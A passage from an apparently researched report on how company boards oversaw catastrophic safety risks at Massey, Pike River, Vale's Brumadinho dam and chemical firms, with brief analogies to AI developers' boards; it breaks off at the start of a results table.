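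MSHA said the company kept "two sets of books" at Upper Big Branch. The law required it to record every hazard in the official set, but miners testified that managers had pressured them not to. One foreman filled in gas readings while the methane detector was switched off.

Managers also punished people who acted on safety problems. When Brian Collins, a foreman, stopped a crew for about an hour to fix the ventilation, a vice president suspended him for three days for "poor work performance". Miners testified that they were reluctant to use the company's hotline for fear of retaliation. MSHA's hotline received no complaints about underground conditions at Upper Big Branch for about four years. Guards at the gate radioed ahead when inspectors arrived, which gave people underground time to hide problems. A jury later convicted Massey's head of security at the mine of lying to investigators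 about the warnings.

The information lost more detail between the mine and the board. Jonah Bowles, the safety director of a neighbouring Massey operation, attended monthly meetings with the company's vice president for safety. He testified that they usually discussed how many violations each mine had received, "but not picking out exactly what violation it was". He also wrote the estimated cost of each violation on the notice before sending it to the operation's president. If the committee's quarterly reports drew on the same material, the directors would have seen how many violations Massey had received, but not that the rules it had broken were the ones that prevent explosions.

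BP's directors had taken too much comfort from accurate injury rates. Massey's rates were also reassuring, but wrong. In June 2010, Blankenship told a US senator that Massey's rate of accidents causing lost work had fallen by 90 per cent and had been better than the industry average in 17 of the last 19 years. McAteer and colleagues found more than two dozen injuries at Upper Big Branch alone that Massey had not reported. The company's safety programme was also biased towards everyday accidents. Blankenship praised its reflective clothing, protective boots and seat belts, which are worthwhile but do not control methane.

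It is unclear whether any director knew about the second set of books. The committee could have written its quarterly reports in good faith and still misinformed the board.

### What Massey's directors said in their defence

The directors argued in court that they had been active on safety. After the settlement the board commissioned a "Hazard Elimination Program" to identify and fix problem areas. Massey's violations per inspection day were slightly above the industry average in 2008 and slightly below it in 2009. The directors said the total number of violations was rising because MSHA had stepped up enforcement across the industry. Inman also shared Blankenship's opinion that the agency favoured the unions and paid particular attention to Massey's mostly non-union mines.

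Some of this is fair. A company with many mines will have many inspections, so a rate is a better measure than a total, and inspectors do become stricter from time to time. But Massey had dozens of mines, and a company-wide average could look normal while one mine was extremely dangerous. In 2009, MSHA ordered miners out of parts of Upper Big Branch 48 times for repeated serious violations that the company knew about or should have known about, nearly 19 times the national rate. An AI developer's board that saw only an average for all training runs could similarly miss one that was badly monitored.

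The directors could have discovered this without the hidden books, because Massey had received every one of those orders. Citations across the company rose each year from 2005 to 2009, and MSHA issued 10,653 citations and orders in 2009. The directors discussed the increase but accepted an explanation that blamed the regulator. In Strine's account, they directed none of their efforts at Blankenship or the rest of top management.

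Stockholders, including the same Manville trust, sued the directors again within weeks, as Claims Journal's *Investor Suit Targets Massey Directors, Execs Over West Virginia Mine Blast* (2010) reported. They alleged that the independent directors had treated safety oversight as a formality. Strine's preliminary view, before any trial, was that the claim was strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss. The board appears to have started the Hazard Elimination Program, which counts in the directors' favour, but there is no evidence that the managers opposed it or that it stopped any work they wanted to do.

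### How the board parted with Blankenship

The board could remove Blankenship, and eventually it did. At first Inman defended Blankenship in public, believing that it is usually a mistake to change leaders during a crisis. In August 2010 the board appointed two new independent directors, Linda Welty and Robert Holland, to an advisory committee. The committee, which hired its own law firm, was to consider whether Massey should pursue the stockholders' claims and whether it should change its management or operations.

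By 20 November they had told the other independent directors that safety procedures across Massey's mines were inadequate and that they were concerned about keeping Blankenship as chief executive. The independent directors then told Blankenship to stop attacking MSHA in public. Blankenship complained of "constraints" on running the company, and Inman suggested retirement. Blankenship left on 3 December with a severance package of about $12 million.

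In three months, Welty and Holland had given the board a blunter assessment than the safety committee is known to have given it in two years. It helped that they were new, had no earlier decisions to defend and had chosen their own advisers. Their task was also easier because by then 29 men were dead, the share price had fallen sharply and other coal companies wanted to buy Massey. Even so, the board did not take all of their advice. It set aside their suggestion of a panel of outside safety experts because the panel might discourage buyers. The following January, Massey agreed to merge with another coal company, Alpha Natural Resources.

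### Pike River's need for coal

Pike River Coal was a much smaller company, with 174 employees and a mine still under development. The Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy gives the fullest account of the company's board in *What happened at Pike River* (2012), which draws on extensive evidence from the chair, John Dow. Gordon Ward, the chief executive until September 2010, moved to Australia and refused to give evidence to the Commission.

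The company badly needed to sell coal. Production was years behind schedule, managers had repeatedly cut their estimates of what the mine could produce, and the company had to look for more funding because it lacked revenue. The main mining method, which used jets of high-pressure water, had major problems from the start. In July 2010 the company introduced a bonus for getting this method going and deducted $200 for each shift a worker missed, including for sickness.

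Pike River's systems for ventilation, methane drainage and gas monitoring were unfinished, and the mine had no suitable second exit for an emergency. It had six mine managers in the two years after it was classed as a gassy mine. The health and safety manager estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of the workers had never worked in an underground mine. Yet in September 2010 the company told the New Zealand stock exchange that it had "a strong safety culture which is fostered by management".

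The Commission concluded that a large volume of methane caused the first explosion, on 19 November, but did not determine exactly where the gas came from or what ignited it. World Coal's *Pike River mine deaths could have been prevented* quotes the Commission's finding that mining "should have stopped until the risks could be properly managed." The Commission also blamed the Department of Labour, the safety regulator, for letting the mine operate.

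### A committee that had stopped meeting

Pike River's health, safety and environment committee had two members, Dow and another director, Professor Raymond Meyer. Its charter required it to assess how well management was leading on safety, receive reports of significant incidents, review how the company identified and managed its hazards, and monitor compliance with the law.

Pike River's safety committee was supposed to meet every six months. When the mine exploded, the committee had not met for 13 months, though the full board had discussed safety at its meeting four days before. The board had scheduled its own meetings for 2011 but none for the committee. Dow explained that the whole board had been taking more interest in safety.

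That would have been a reasonable arrangement for such a small board if the directors had received the information the committee was meant to obtain. The board met monthly, and its papers included an operations report with a section on health and safety, which mostly gave injury rates and time lost through accidents. It contained no analysis of near misses, and the directors appear to have received nothing to show that the gas monitoring and ventilation were working. Dow said the board was getting "quite a lot of good information" and was comfortable with it.

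The directors came closest to testing that information on 15 November, when they asked about the mine's safety systems at the first board meeting attended by Douglas White, the new general manager. According to Human Factors 101's *Pike River mine disaster*, the mine manager told them methane was more a daily nuisance than a significant problem.

### The methane readings

The *Commission's Report* of the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy explains that methane is explosive when it makes up 5 to 15 per cent of the air. During five days in October 2010, workers recorded levels above 5 per cent six times. The Commission found 21 such warnings in the 48 days before the explosion, according to RNZ (2012), New Zealand's public radio broadcaster.

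The readings were in the mine's own reports. As far as the Commission's account shows, Pike River's managers, unlike Massey's, had not kept a separate set of books to hide them from inspectors. But nobody properly collected and analysed the incidents for executives, and the board never heard about many of the most dangerous ones. Dow told the Commission that the October readings were "very much the prerogative of the onsite management team" and that the directors would have expected to hear about them at their next meeting.

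Monthly reporting is too slow for a methane hazard, so the managers needed the authority and the duty to stop work at once. The committee could have made sure they had both, and asked for a report each time methane passed a set level, including what the managers did in response.

One incident in June should have worried the committee even without any reading above 5 per cent. Air had recirculated in the mine, which can carry methane back to where people are working. A deputy, an official who supervised safety underground, blamed inadequate ventilation, leadership, engineering and maintenance, as well as a failure to enforce safety rules. The Commission asked Dow whether the committee would have wanted to check that these problems had been fixed. "No," Dow answered, saying they were operational issues for management to follow up.

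### Two outside reports

The directors also missed warnings from outside the company. In July 2010, Hawcroft, a firm that surveyed mines for insurers, reported that Pike River still needed the broad risk assessment that Hawcroft had recommended the year before. Managers also had not finished assessing the risks of the ventilation system, water-jet mining, or windblast, the rush of air when a mine roof collapses. Hawcroft rated a methane explosion as "possible". The board knew that the survey existed, but Dow had not read it and nobody briefed the directors on it. Dow did not think such a document would normally come to the board.

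Dow had helped bring about the other review. In August 2009 a professional colleague raised concerns with Dow about training and culture at the mine. Dow, who was also worried about the turnover of senior managers, spoke to David Stewart, an experienced mining consultant. Stewart proposed an audit of the mine's legal compliance, and Dow referred him to Peter Whittall, one of the company's top executives. Stewart visited the mine eight times between February and April 2010 and found serious problems with safety-critical systems.

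Dow never asked for Stewart's reports, though the two spoke afterwards about how the work had gone. The company's health and safety manager did not see the reports either. Dow said in evidence that management had engaged Stewart and that Stewart had not expected the reports to go to the chair. Both points were true, but Dow had worried enough about the mine's management to involve a consultant, and then left that management to decide what to do about the findings.

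The committee once recommended independent audits of the mine's safety systems. Senior managers wanted to wait until the systems were established, and the committee agreed. But miners were already working underground and depending on those systems. An auditor learns little from a half-built system, but if these were too new to audit, that was a reason to delay mining rather than the audit. In the Commission's account, this is the clearest case of the committee wanting something that management did not, and management got its way.

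### Dow's evidence and the Commission's judgment

Dow defended himself by drawing a strict line between governing a company and running it, which he compared to the division between "church and state". He said that the site managers were competent and that the board had every confidence in them. He also said that they could raise concerns with him formally or informally, including at company dinners and barbecues, and that he was surprised they had not. He accepted that many serious incidents had gone unreported to the board but denied that this meant the reporting system had failed.

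This view has some merit, because part-time directors cannot run a mine, and a chair who gives orders to the site staff may confuse everyone about who is in charge. None of Pike River's directors appears to have had experience of underground coal mining in the area. They were aware of this gap, and at the time of the explosion they were looking for new directors with underground coal mining experience.

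The Royal Commission rejected the comparison with church and state. It reasoned that managers act with authority delegated by the board, so the board has to hold them "strictly and continuously to account". It said Dow generally assumed that things were under control "unless told otherwise", and found that this attitude, together with the executives' approach, had exposed the workers to risk. Caruana's *Pike report passes damning indictment on management neglect* quotes the commission's wider finding that the directors "did not ensure that health and safety was being properly managed".

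The judgment relies little on hindsight. Hawcroft and Stewart wrote their reports months before the explosion, and a director could have understood the main points without being a ventilation engineer. The committee's charter already required it to examine the company's hazards, although New Zealand law at the time put no specific safety duty on individual directors. The law has since given company officers such a duty.

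### A dominant executive and a trusting board

Neither committee is known to have stopped or delayed any mining. The reasons differed enough that the same reform would not have fixed both committees.

Massey's directors accepted a safety committee because a lawsuit forced them to, and the committee changed little about who ran the company. It looked independent on paper, with several members who had no management job at Massey and enough votes to control the board. But the directors deferred to Blankenship, partly because some of them agreed with him about the regulator. Managers also hid hazards from inspectors. To find out what was happening underground, the committee would have had to send its own people to visit the mine without notice and talk to miners who had no reason to fear the consequences. It would then have had to confront Blankenship with what they found.

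The directors at Pike River faced far fewer obstacles. Dow chaired both the board and the safety committee, so he had no more senior director to persuade. Two outside experts had already inspected the mine and written down their findings. Managers were under pressure to produce coal, but Dow described no attempt by them to stop the directors from reading anything. The directors trusted the managers to pass on whatever mattered.

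McAteer and colleagues recommended that US law require a board committee to certify every quarter that a company's mines comply with safety regulations, with criminal penalties for directors who negligently or deliberately sign a false certificate. The threat of prosecution might have led Massey's directors to doubt what they were reading, though they would still have needed an honest source of information before signing. At Pike River, the same threat would probably have made the committee meet. A nervous director would also have had good reason to ask for Hawcroft's and Stewart's reports, which the company already had.

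## Vale: the Brumadinho tailings dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, and killed about 270 people. The dam belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers. Just over three years earlier, the Fundão dam in the same state had failed and killed 19 people. Vale owned half of Samarco, the company that ran Fundão, so Vale's board knew before Brumadinho that such a dam could kill people.

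Pike River's directors never read two outside reports that described the danger at their mine. Vale also had outside opinions on its dams, called certificates of stability. The certificate for the Brumadinho dam declared it stable, though some of the engineers behind it had doubted whether they should sign.

### The dam and its certificate

Tailings are the wet, finely ground waste left after a mine extracts the valuable part of the ore. The dam that held them at Brumadinho, known as B1, was 86 metres high and stood above the mine's offices and canteen. Its owners had raised it in stages, building each new section partly on top of the waste behind the last one. This "upstream" method is cheap, but the waste has to be strong enough to help hold up the dam. If wet tailings suddenly lose their strength, they can flow like a liquid, which engineers call liquefaction.

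Vale had stopped adding waste to B1 in 2016, but Brazilian rules still required it to send the mining regulator regular declarations that the dam was stable, with outside engineers checking its condition. The regulator had few inspectors and relied heavily on these declarations. Without a declaration, Vale would have had to stop operations at the dam. An outside engineer could therefore halt work by refusing to approve it, which none of the board committees at BP, Massey or Pike River is known to have done.

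### A safety factor of 1.09

A dam's safety factor is the strength of its slope divided by the forces pushing it to slide. At 1.0, the slope is on the verge of failing. A panel of international experts that Vale convened in 2017 recommended a factor of at least 1.3 for sudden loading, when water has no time to drain out of the tailings. This condition matters most for liquefaction.

B1 fell well short of the safety factor of 1.3 that the experts wanted. In late 2017 Potamos, a Brazilian engineering firm, calculated a factor of 1.06. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection and certification company, then took over the safety review and calculated 1.09, meaning the dam was about 9 per cent stronger than it had to be to stay up. TÜV SÜD's engineers compared their result with a threshold of 1.05 instead of 1.3, and declared the dam stable in June 2018 and again in September.

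B1's safety factor was the best leading indicator anyone had, because the dam gave little visible warning. A safety factor is still an estimate, and a dam with a low one may stand for decades. The technical experts who investigated the collapse found "no apparent signs of distress prior to failure", Claims Journal reported. Vale noted in its *Relatório de Prestação de Contas às Recomendações do CIAEA* (2021), an account of its reforms, that the instruments the industry normally uses could not detect the slow deformation that contributed to the failure, so directors could not have relied on them for a timely warning.

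They would have had time to act on the number, however, because more than a year passed between the first of these calculations and the collapse. Strengthening an upstream dam is slow and can itself be dangerous. Vale began drilling drains into B1 to lower the water level, but gave up in June 2018 after the drilling caused a leak. Moving the canteen would have been much easier, and a committee that met every quarter could have insisted on it.

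### Where the warning stopped

Two days after the collapse, Vale announced an independent committee to investigate it. Ellen Gracie, a former justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, led the committee, with two other outside members and help from lawyers, forensic accountants and engineers. It reported to the board in February 2020. According to Insurance Journal, the committee found that Vale had information about the dam's fragility from 2003 onward and made only limited, ineffective efforts to deal with the problem. Vale's general counsel responded that the report contained "no new facts, nor surprises" (Engineering News, *Vale says 'no new facts' in internal report on deadly dam disaster*, 2020).

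Vale's geotechnical engineers, who looked after the dams, knew about the low safety factor, as did their consultants. In October 2018 an internal report placed B1 in an "attention zone" and put its chance of failing at twice the maximum allowed under Vale's policy. Reuters published these details two weeks after the disaster.

How much the top executives knew is less clear. A Brazilian congressional inquiry found that, weeks before the collapse, chief executive Fabio Schvartsman and other senior executives had received an anonymous e-mail warning of "dams at their limit". Insurance Journal reported that Schvartsman told employees to find out who had written it. The inquiry treated this as evidence that senior management was aware of the danger. That goes a bit far, since an anonymous e-mail about dams in general is less specific than a safety factor for B1. But the e-mail was a warning from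 outside the normal reporting line, and Schvartsman tried to identify its author instead of investigating the allegation.

In October 2024, Brazil's securities regulator fined Gerd Peter Poppinga, the executive in charge of iron ore, 27 million reais for a lack of diligence, but cleared Schvartsman, the chief executive. The criminal case is unresolved. State prosecutors charged Schvartsman and 15 other people with homicide in January 2020 (Jamasmie, *Internal probe confirms Vale knew Brumadinho dam was unsafe*, 2020). None of the 16 was a non-executive director. In April 2026, a higher court allowed the case against Schvartsman to resume (Agência Brasil, *Former Vale head faces retrial over Brumadinho tragedy*, 2026).

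There is even less evidence about the board. Vale's directors had advisory committees for sustainability and for compliance and risk at the time, but none devoted to dams, and no published finding establishes that any of these committees saw the figure of 1.09. Two of the 25 recommendations from Gracie's committee suggest why this is hard to find out. One was to keep fuller minutes of the executives' meetings, and the other was to write rules for the management subcommittee that dealt with operational risk. A warning given "for information" in 2018 may therefore have left little record. Vale says it has since added detail to its minutes on items that executives discuss without voting, so that people can understand them later.

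By contrast, Vale readily shared the certification results, telling investors that all of its dams were certified as stable. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued over such statements in April 2022. A director who saw the same figure would have had an indicator of catastrophic risk, which BP's injury rates did not provide. But the figure counted signed certificates, so a dam that had barely passed a lowered threshold looked the same as one that had passed by a wide margin.

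Vale's review of its other dams after the collapse shows how much the signatures had concealed. The company reviewed the inspection reports from September 2018, the month TÜV SÜD had last declared B1 stable. It then declared emergencies at four of the dams it considered most critical, and people living just downstream had to leave their homes.

### The certifier's own account

Before signing for B1, the TÜV SÜD engineer Makoto Namba told colleagues in a May 2018 e-mail that the dam looked likely to miss the minimum of 1.3. If it did, Namba wrote, the firm strictly speaking could not sign the declaration, and the mine would have to stop work. Namba expected Vale to pressure the firm and ask whether it would sign anyway.

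After the collapse, Namba told the police that a Vale manager had asked in a meeting whether TÜV SÜD was going to sign or not. He said he took the question as pressure and thought the firm might lose its contract. As a suspect, Namba had reason to blame Vale, but his e-mail is harder to dismiss because he wrote it eight months before the collapse.

Vale chose the certifier, paid it and could replace it. TÜV SÜD also did other work for Vale, so a refusal might have cost it more than one fee. Potamos, which had calculated the lower figure, had already lost its part in the review. These incentives could influence an engineer without a bribe, because the right threshold was partly a matter of professional judgement and only one answer would satisfy Vale. Vale had more reason to press for a favourable certificate than for a report with no consequences, and that pressure made the certificate less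 reliable. AI developers also usually choose the outside organisations that evaluate their models.

TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse. The SEC accused Vale of having "improperly obtained stability declarations", as quoted in NYU Law's database of securities cases. Vale denied the SEC's allegations, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety* (2022). It settled the lawsuit in March 2023 for $55.9 million.

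Brazil's comptroller general, the CGU, reached a similar conclusion about the information the regulator had received. It fined Vale about 86.3 million reais in August 2022, according to CGU's *Nota Técnica 2894/2022* (2022). Vale challenged the fine, but the Superior Court of Justice rejected its arguments. Judge Regina Helena Costa found that Vale had given the authorities inadequate information and left out relevant facts about the dam, Brasil de Fato reported. The CGU also accused TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary of issuing fraudulent documents and helping Vale do the same. The draft penalty in CGU's *Nota Técnica 2449/2024* (2024) was 18,210.51 reais, or about $3,500, which would hardly have outweighed the fear of losing a large client.

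### What Vale's board changed

Vale accepted all of Gracie's recommendations, many of which dealt with how safety information gets from the dam to the company's leadership. Vale increased the number of engineers and geologists working on dam safety in its Brazilian iron ore business from 80 to 224, and stopped basing their bonuses on financial and production targets. It created a safety division separate from the mining businesses, led by an executive who reports to the chief executive. The heads of internal audit and the whistleblowing channel now report to a chief compliance officer, who reports to the board.

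The certifiers' job also changed. Vale admitted that the old inspections could give auditors only a "photograph" of a dam. An outside "engineer of record" now monitors each dam continuously and writes a monthly report, and the stability declaration is supposed to be based on that work. Vale also periodically checks how much its contractors depend on it for income. This directly addresses the pressure Namba described, though Vale still pays them.

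The board had lacked independence and expertise. From April 2019, only three of its 13 members were independent. It added two directors with mining experience in December 2019, and in 2021 Vale changed its bylaws to require at least seven independent directors. A new board committee on operational excellence and risk took charge of 11 of Gracie's recommendations.

Vale reported that it had completed 92 per cent of its planned actions by the end of 2020. Its own internal auditors checked the figure, and they had acquired a technical team for engineering and operational safety only late that year. Vale also began dismantling its upstream dams, but Brazil had banned the design after the disaster, so this is weak evidence that the directors were now prepared to overrule management.

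### A direct line to the board

Three organisations set out to write rules for the whole industry: the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), which represents large mining companies; the UN Environment Programme; and the Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-backed network of investors. The result, Global Tailings Review's *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management*, came out in August 2020.

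The standard requires every company to appoint an accountable executive for the safety of its tailings dams, who answers to the chief executive and must communicate regularly with the board. Either the executive or the board can initiate this communication, so the executive does not have to wait for the chief executive to put dams on the agenda. The board has to document how it holds the executive to account. This arrangement would have been a considerable improvement at BP or Pike River, where a warning had to pass through several rounds of summarising to reach the board.

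The standard also requires an engineer of record for each dam and periodic safety reviews by independent engineers. The most dangerous dams need an independent review board, whose members must certify in writing that they follow good practice on conflicts of interest. Companies must also publish information about their dams, including the consequences of a failure and the main findings of safety reviews. Outsiders can compare one year's disclosure with the next, or ask why a dam is missing.

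A weak point in this design is that the independent review board reports to the accountable executive, so the same person receives the most important outside warnings and speaks to the directors about them. The standard does not prevent that person from also running production. Under the new structure Vale described in 2021, the executive director of the business that owns a dam has primary responsibility for it. At Brumadinho that would have been Poppinga, whom the securities regulator later fined.

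For two years after the disaster, a committee of outside dam experts assessed Vale's dams and made recommendations directly to the board. In April 2021 its members were due to move to the new independent review boards. The directors could still invite them to meetings, but under the standard the experts formally report to an executive.

### Compliance and criticism

ICMM's members promised to bring their most dangerous dams into line with the standard by August 2023 and the rest by August 2025. In November 2025, ICMM reported that 67 per cent of its members' 836 facilities conformed fully and the others partially. *GISTM gaining traction* (Haripersad, 2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of the facilities with "extreme" or "very high" consequences conformed by August 2025. That is real progress, and the companies sensibly started with the dams that could kill the most people, but some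 of those dams still fell short of full conformance two years after their deadline. Smaller companies outside ICMM have made no such promise.

Conformance measures management systems, so a company can have an accountable executive, a review board and a published report while a particular dam remains weak. Bovim, in *Tailings governance enters a new phase*, pointed to a series of tailings failures in 2025 and argued that companies' compliance needs independent assessment. (Bovim runs Insight Terra and writes as a vendor, so has a commercial interest in the argument.) ICMM was more positive, telling Sustainable Investor that boards and senior managers had become more involved since the standard appeared.

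Andrew Hopkins, who had criticised the confusion over safety indicators after Texas City, and Deanna Kemp, a specialist in mining's effects on communities, were on the expert panel that drafted the standard. In their book *Credibility Crisis* (2021), they criticised the mining industry's influence over it. ICMM was one of the three convenors, and all three had to endorse the final text, so the companies that would have to follow the standard could hold out for weaker rules. Hopkins has also long argued that safety specialists need a reporting line separate from production all the way to the top of a company, an arrangement the standard only partly adopts.

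In January 2025, the standard's three convenors launched the Global Tailings Management Institute to check compliance (UNEP, *New independent institute to drive and assess the implementation*, 2025). Its first priority is to run a system of audits and publish their outcomes, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Global tailings institute advances toward certification rollout with leadership changes*. The institute's chair, Mark Cutifani, is a former chief executive of the mining company Anglo American and has also chaired Vale's base metals business. The audits will be more credible than the certificate for B1 if mining companies cannot choose an auditor for its willingness to sign.

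## Chemical companies and the evidence that board oversight can work

BP, Massey, Pike River and Vale became case studies because people died, so their boards naturally look ineffective. Finding out whether board oversight ever works also requires looking at companies that avoided disasters or changed after them, and at studies that compare many companies. The chemical and fuel storage industries are a good place to start because regulators and trade bodies have been telling company boards how to oversee catastrophic risks since 2009.

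### What the inquiries said about directors

In December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical, escaped from a Union Carbide insecticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Scientists working for the Indian government and for Union Carbide investigated how water had got into a storage tank and set off the reaction. Both teams concentrated on the plant and said little about board oversight. In 2010 an Indian court convicted seven former officials of Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary of causing death by negligence, including Keshub Mahindra, its former non-executive chairman. Courts rarely hold non-executive directors criminally responsible for industrial accidents, but this verdict came 25 years after the leak, too late to give other boards much guidance.

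Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, exploded in December 2005, nine months after Texas City and for a similar reason. A petrol tank overfilled while its gauge was stuck, and a separate switch meant to cut off the flow failed. The explosion injured 43 people but killed nobody, and it cost more than £1 billion. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, and the Environment Agency secured convictions against five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield 20 years on* (2025).

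The Buncefield investigators borrowed some of the Baker Panel's findings about leadership and independent monitoring, Process Engineering's *Buncefield board demands major safety changes* reported. After the trials, regulators published a fuller account, *Buncefield: Why did it happen?*. Its lessons for the industry included the need for boards to be involved and competent, according to SHP's *Need to maintain operations outweighed safety, Buncefield report reveals*. This advice was for every company with a major hazard and did not depend on showing what particular directors had known. Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Begins In the Board Room* noted that the depot's tank-filling systems were deficient even though independent auditors had checked them.

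Boards received less attention after a chemical release killed four workers at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in November 2014. DuPont had long had a good record on personal safety, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *DuPont La Porte Board Update* (2015) noted that this was the company's third fatal accident since 2010, each at a different site. The agency also found that DuPont had not properly implemented its corporate process safety system at La Porte, EHS Daily Advisor reported. The agency's final report, *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019), listed three key issues: emergency planning, process safety management and assessment of the safety culture. It did not list oversight by DuPont's directors, although the same agency had criticised BP's board by name after Texas City. Investigators may not examine every board, so a lack of criticism does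 not show that directors did well.

DuPont also had a partial success at La Porte. After Bhopal, it redesigned the part of the plant that used methyl isocyanate to make it safer, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Safety Board Uncovers Flaws at the DuPont Insecticide Plant*. But the agency said at a public meeting in 2015 that the company had not broadly extended those measures to two other toxic chemicals in the same building, chlorine and methyl mercaptan. Methyl mercaptan killed the four workers. The agency did not say whether directors or managers had ordered the redesign. A director who knew about the redesign could have asked which other chemicals at La Porte could kill people in the same way.

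### What the guidance asks of boards

After Buncefield, regulators, trade associations and unions formed the Process Safety Leadership Group (PSLG). *PSLG Principles of Process Safety Leadership* (2009) sets out eight principles, which begin with clear leadership and call for board involvement and competence. The group wanted at least one board member to be "fully conversant" with process safety and to tell the board how its decisions would affect process safety. BP had declined to appoint such a director. The group also wanted boards to review leading and lagging indicators routinely, publish the company's performance and involve the workforce in designing safety controls.

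The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy countries, went into more detail in *Corporate Governance for Process Safety* (2012). It divided good oversight into five elements and gave leaders questions to answer themselves, without passing them to the safety manager:

| Element | What leaders should do | A question for them |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and culture | Encourage people to report bad news | Is process safety on the agenda of every board meeting? |
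| Risk awareness | Take part personally in assessing the risks of budget cuts | Do bonuses encourage production at the expense of safety? |
| Information | Monitor indicators and near misses for each site and the whole company | Do audits check that procedures control the risk, or only that staff comply? |
| Competence | Get expert advice before making commercial decisions | Do leaders stay long enough to see the results of their decisions? |
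| Action | Make sure that fixes follow audits and incidents promptly | Are leaders accountable for finishing them? |

A director at BP, Massey or Pike River would have had trouble with several of these questions. The OECD also asks leaders what their first reaction would be if an operator had shut down a plant with high running costs. It recommends learning from organisations that investigate weak signals and accept more false alarms than most process companies do. An AI developer's directors could ask themselves how they would first react if a researcher paused an expensive training run over what turned out to be a false alarm.

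Neither set of guidance recommends a board safety committee or giving non-executive directors the power to halt a plant. The OECD addresses chief executives, other managers and directors together as "senior leaders", so a board could follow its advice while leaving every decision to halt a plant to management. PSLG made an exception for companies whose boards are outside the UK, making their most senior UK managers responsible for showing leadership.

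In 2021, UK regulators began inspecting leadership at sites with major chemical hazards to test how well companies follow the principles. According to the COMAH Strategic Forum's *Process Safety Leadership* (2023), which drew on the first 19 inspections, 36 per cent of the rated companies received one of the top two ratings, 36 per cent the middle one and 28 per cent a lower one. Inspectors served three formal improvement notices on the worst performer. *Competent Authority's Messages to Industry*, by Cockton, Walker and Nicholas, lists problems that inspectors found in 2021, including leaders who did not receive bad news, boards on which nobody was accountable for process safety, and too much reliance on safety managers. The regulators chose many of the sites because they were worried about them, so the industry as a whole probably performs better than these companies did.

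HSE also inspected 13 offshore oil and gas operators between 2022 and 2024. HSE (2025) credited the programme with major safety improvements but found the industry willing to let safety barriers deteriorate further instead of fixing them. *Two Decades After Buncefield, Leadership Remains the True Safety System*, by Gus Carroll, who chairs the COMAH Strategic Forum, draws on more than 30 HSE interventions. Carroll wrote that leaders knew they were responsible for major hazards, but few had any structured training in them. The guidance seems to have persuaded boards that they are responsible for catastrophic risk without making most of them good at overseeing it.

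Investigators may examine boards more closely in future. The COMAH Competent Authority (2019), which enforces the UK's major hazard rules, told its staff to consider how leadership failures at board level might have contributed to a major incident.

### Costly operations that companies stopped or changed

ExxonMobil's Blackbeard well is the best-known example of an oil company giving up an expensive operation because it was dangerous. By August 2006, the company had spent nearly $200 million and drilled to more than 30,000 feet in the shallow waters of the Gulf of Mexico. The well was close to its target, but ExxonMobil abandoned it because its drillers feared that the extreme pressure and temperature could make them lose control. Management made the decision under Rex Tillerson, who had become chief executive that January, and no board committee is known to have taken part.

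Two years later another company, McMoRan, re-entered the well and drilled almost 3,000 feet deeper without a blowout. ExxonMobil may still have been right to stop, since most dangerous operations end safely. Managers find it hard to stop because, like ExxonMobil, they know exactly how much they have spent but can't know what harm they have avoided.

ExxonMobil traces much of its caution to the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that ran aground in Alaska in 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Exxon's executives responded with the Operations Integrity Management System, a company-wide set of rules for assessing risks, operating equipment and investigating incidents. Under pressure from public pension funds, Exxon also appointed an oceanographer, John Steele, as a director and set up a board committee on public issues. There is little evidence that the committee affected how Exxon drilled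 wells or ran ships. The executives' rules did affect those operations, but they did not prevent a 2015 explosion at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California.

At the aluminium company Alcoa, it was again the chief executive who acted. Paul O'Neill took over in 1987 and told investors that worker safety would be the first priority. Over the next 13 years, injuries that kept workers off the job for at least a day fell from 1.86 to about 0.2 per 100 workers. This was mostly progress in personal safety, so it does not show that Alcoa had become better at preventing explosions.

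O'Neill's response to a warning in 1996 is more relevant. At Alcoa's annual meeting, a Benedictine nun said fumes at one of the company's plants in Mexico had made workers ill. O'Neill investigated, found that local managers had known about the problem but had not told headquarters, and dismissed one of the company's most senior executives. Vale's chief executive also received a warning from outside the normal reporting line, but tried to find out who had sent it.

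These cases fit the wider research on executives. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026) reviewed studies that link visible, engaged senior managers to fewer incidents and link overconfident or short-term managers to more injuries.

None of the inquiries discussed so far found that a board committee had stopped an operation that managers wanted to continue. Boards still had some influence, because they appointed and kept chief executives like O'Neill. But a company that depends on a cautious chief executive may become less cautious when that person leaves or changes their mind. A committee with real authority would be most useful then, but these cases do not show one being used.

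### Studies of many companies

Two older studies found board environmental committees largely symbolic. *Environmental Performance and Executive Compensation* (Berrone and Gomez-Mejia, 2009) followed 469 US companies over several years. In polluting industries, chief executives earned more when their companies performed better environmentally. But companies with an environmental committee and an explicit policy of paying for environmental results did not reward environmental strategies more than other companies did. This finding concerns pay and does not show that the committees failed to reduce pollution.

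Rodrigue, Magnan and Cho (2013), in *Is Environmental Governance Substantive or Symbolic?*, studied environmental performance in environmentally sensitive industries and concluded that companies used environmental governance mainly to manage how others saw them. However, companies that included environmental incentives in pay also did more to prevent pollution. Directors interviewed for the study described these arrangements as protection against reputational damage or trouble with regulators. That motive can still reduce pollution that regulators and the public can see, but it helps less with a hazard that stays invisible until an accident.

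A much larger study is more encouraging. Chu, Li and Zou (2025), in *Corporate Social Responsibility Committee*, collected data on 18,643 listed companies in 71 countries from 2002 to 2018. About one in ten had at some point voluntarily set up a board committee for social or environmental matters. The researchers compared each company's record with and without a committee, allowing for changes common to all companies in a given year and for features such as size, profits and board independence. They could do this only for the minority that published figures on injuries or emissions. Having a committee went with these differences:

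| Outcome | One year later | Two years later | Three years later |
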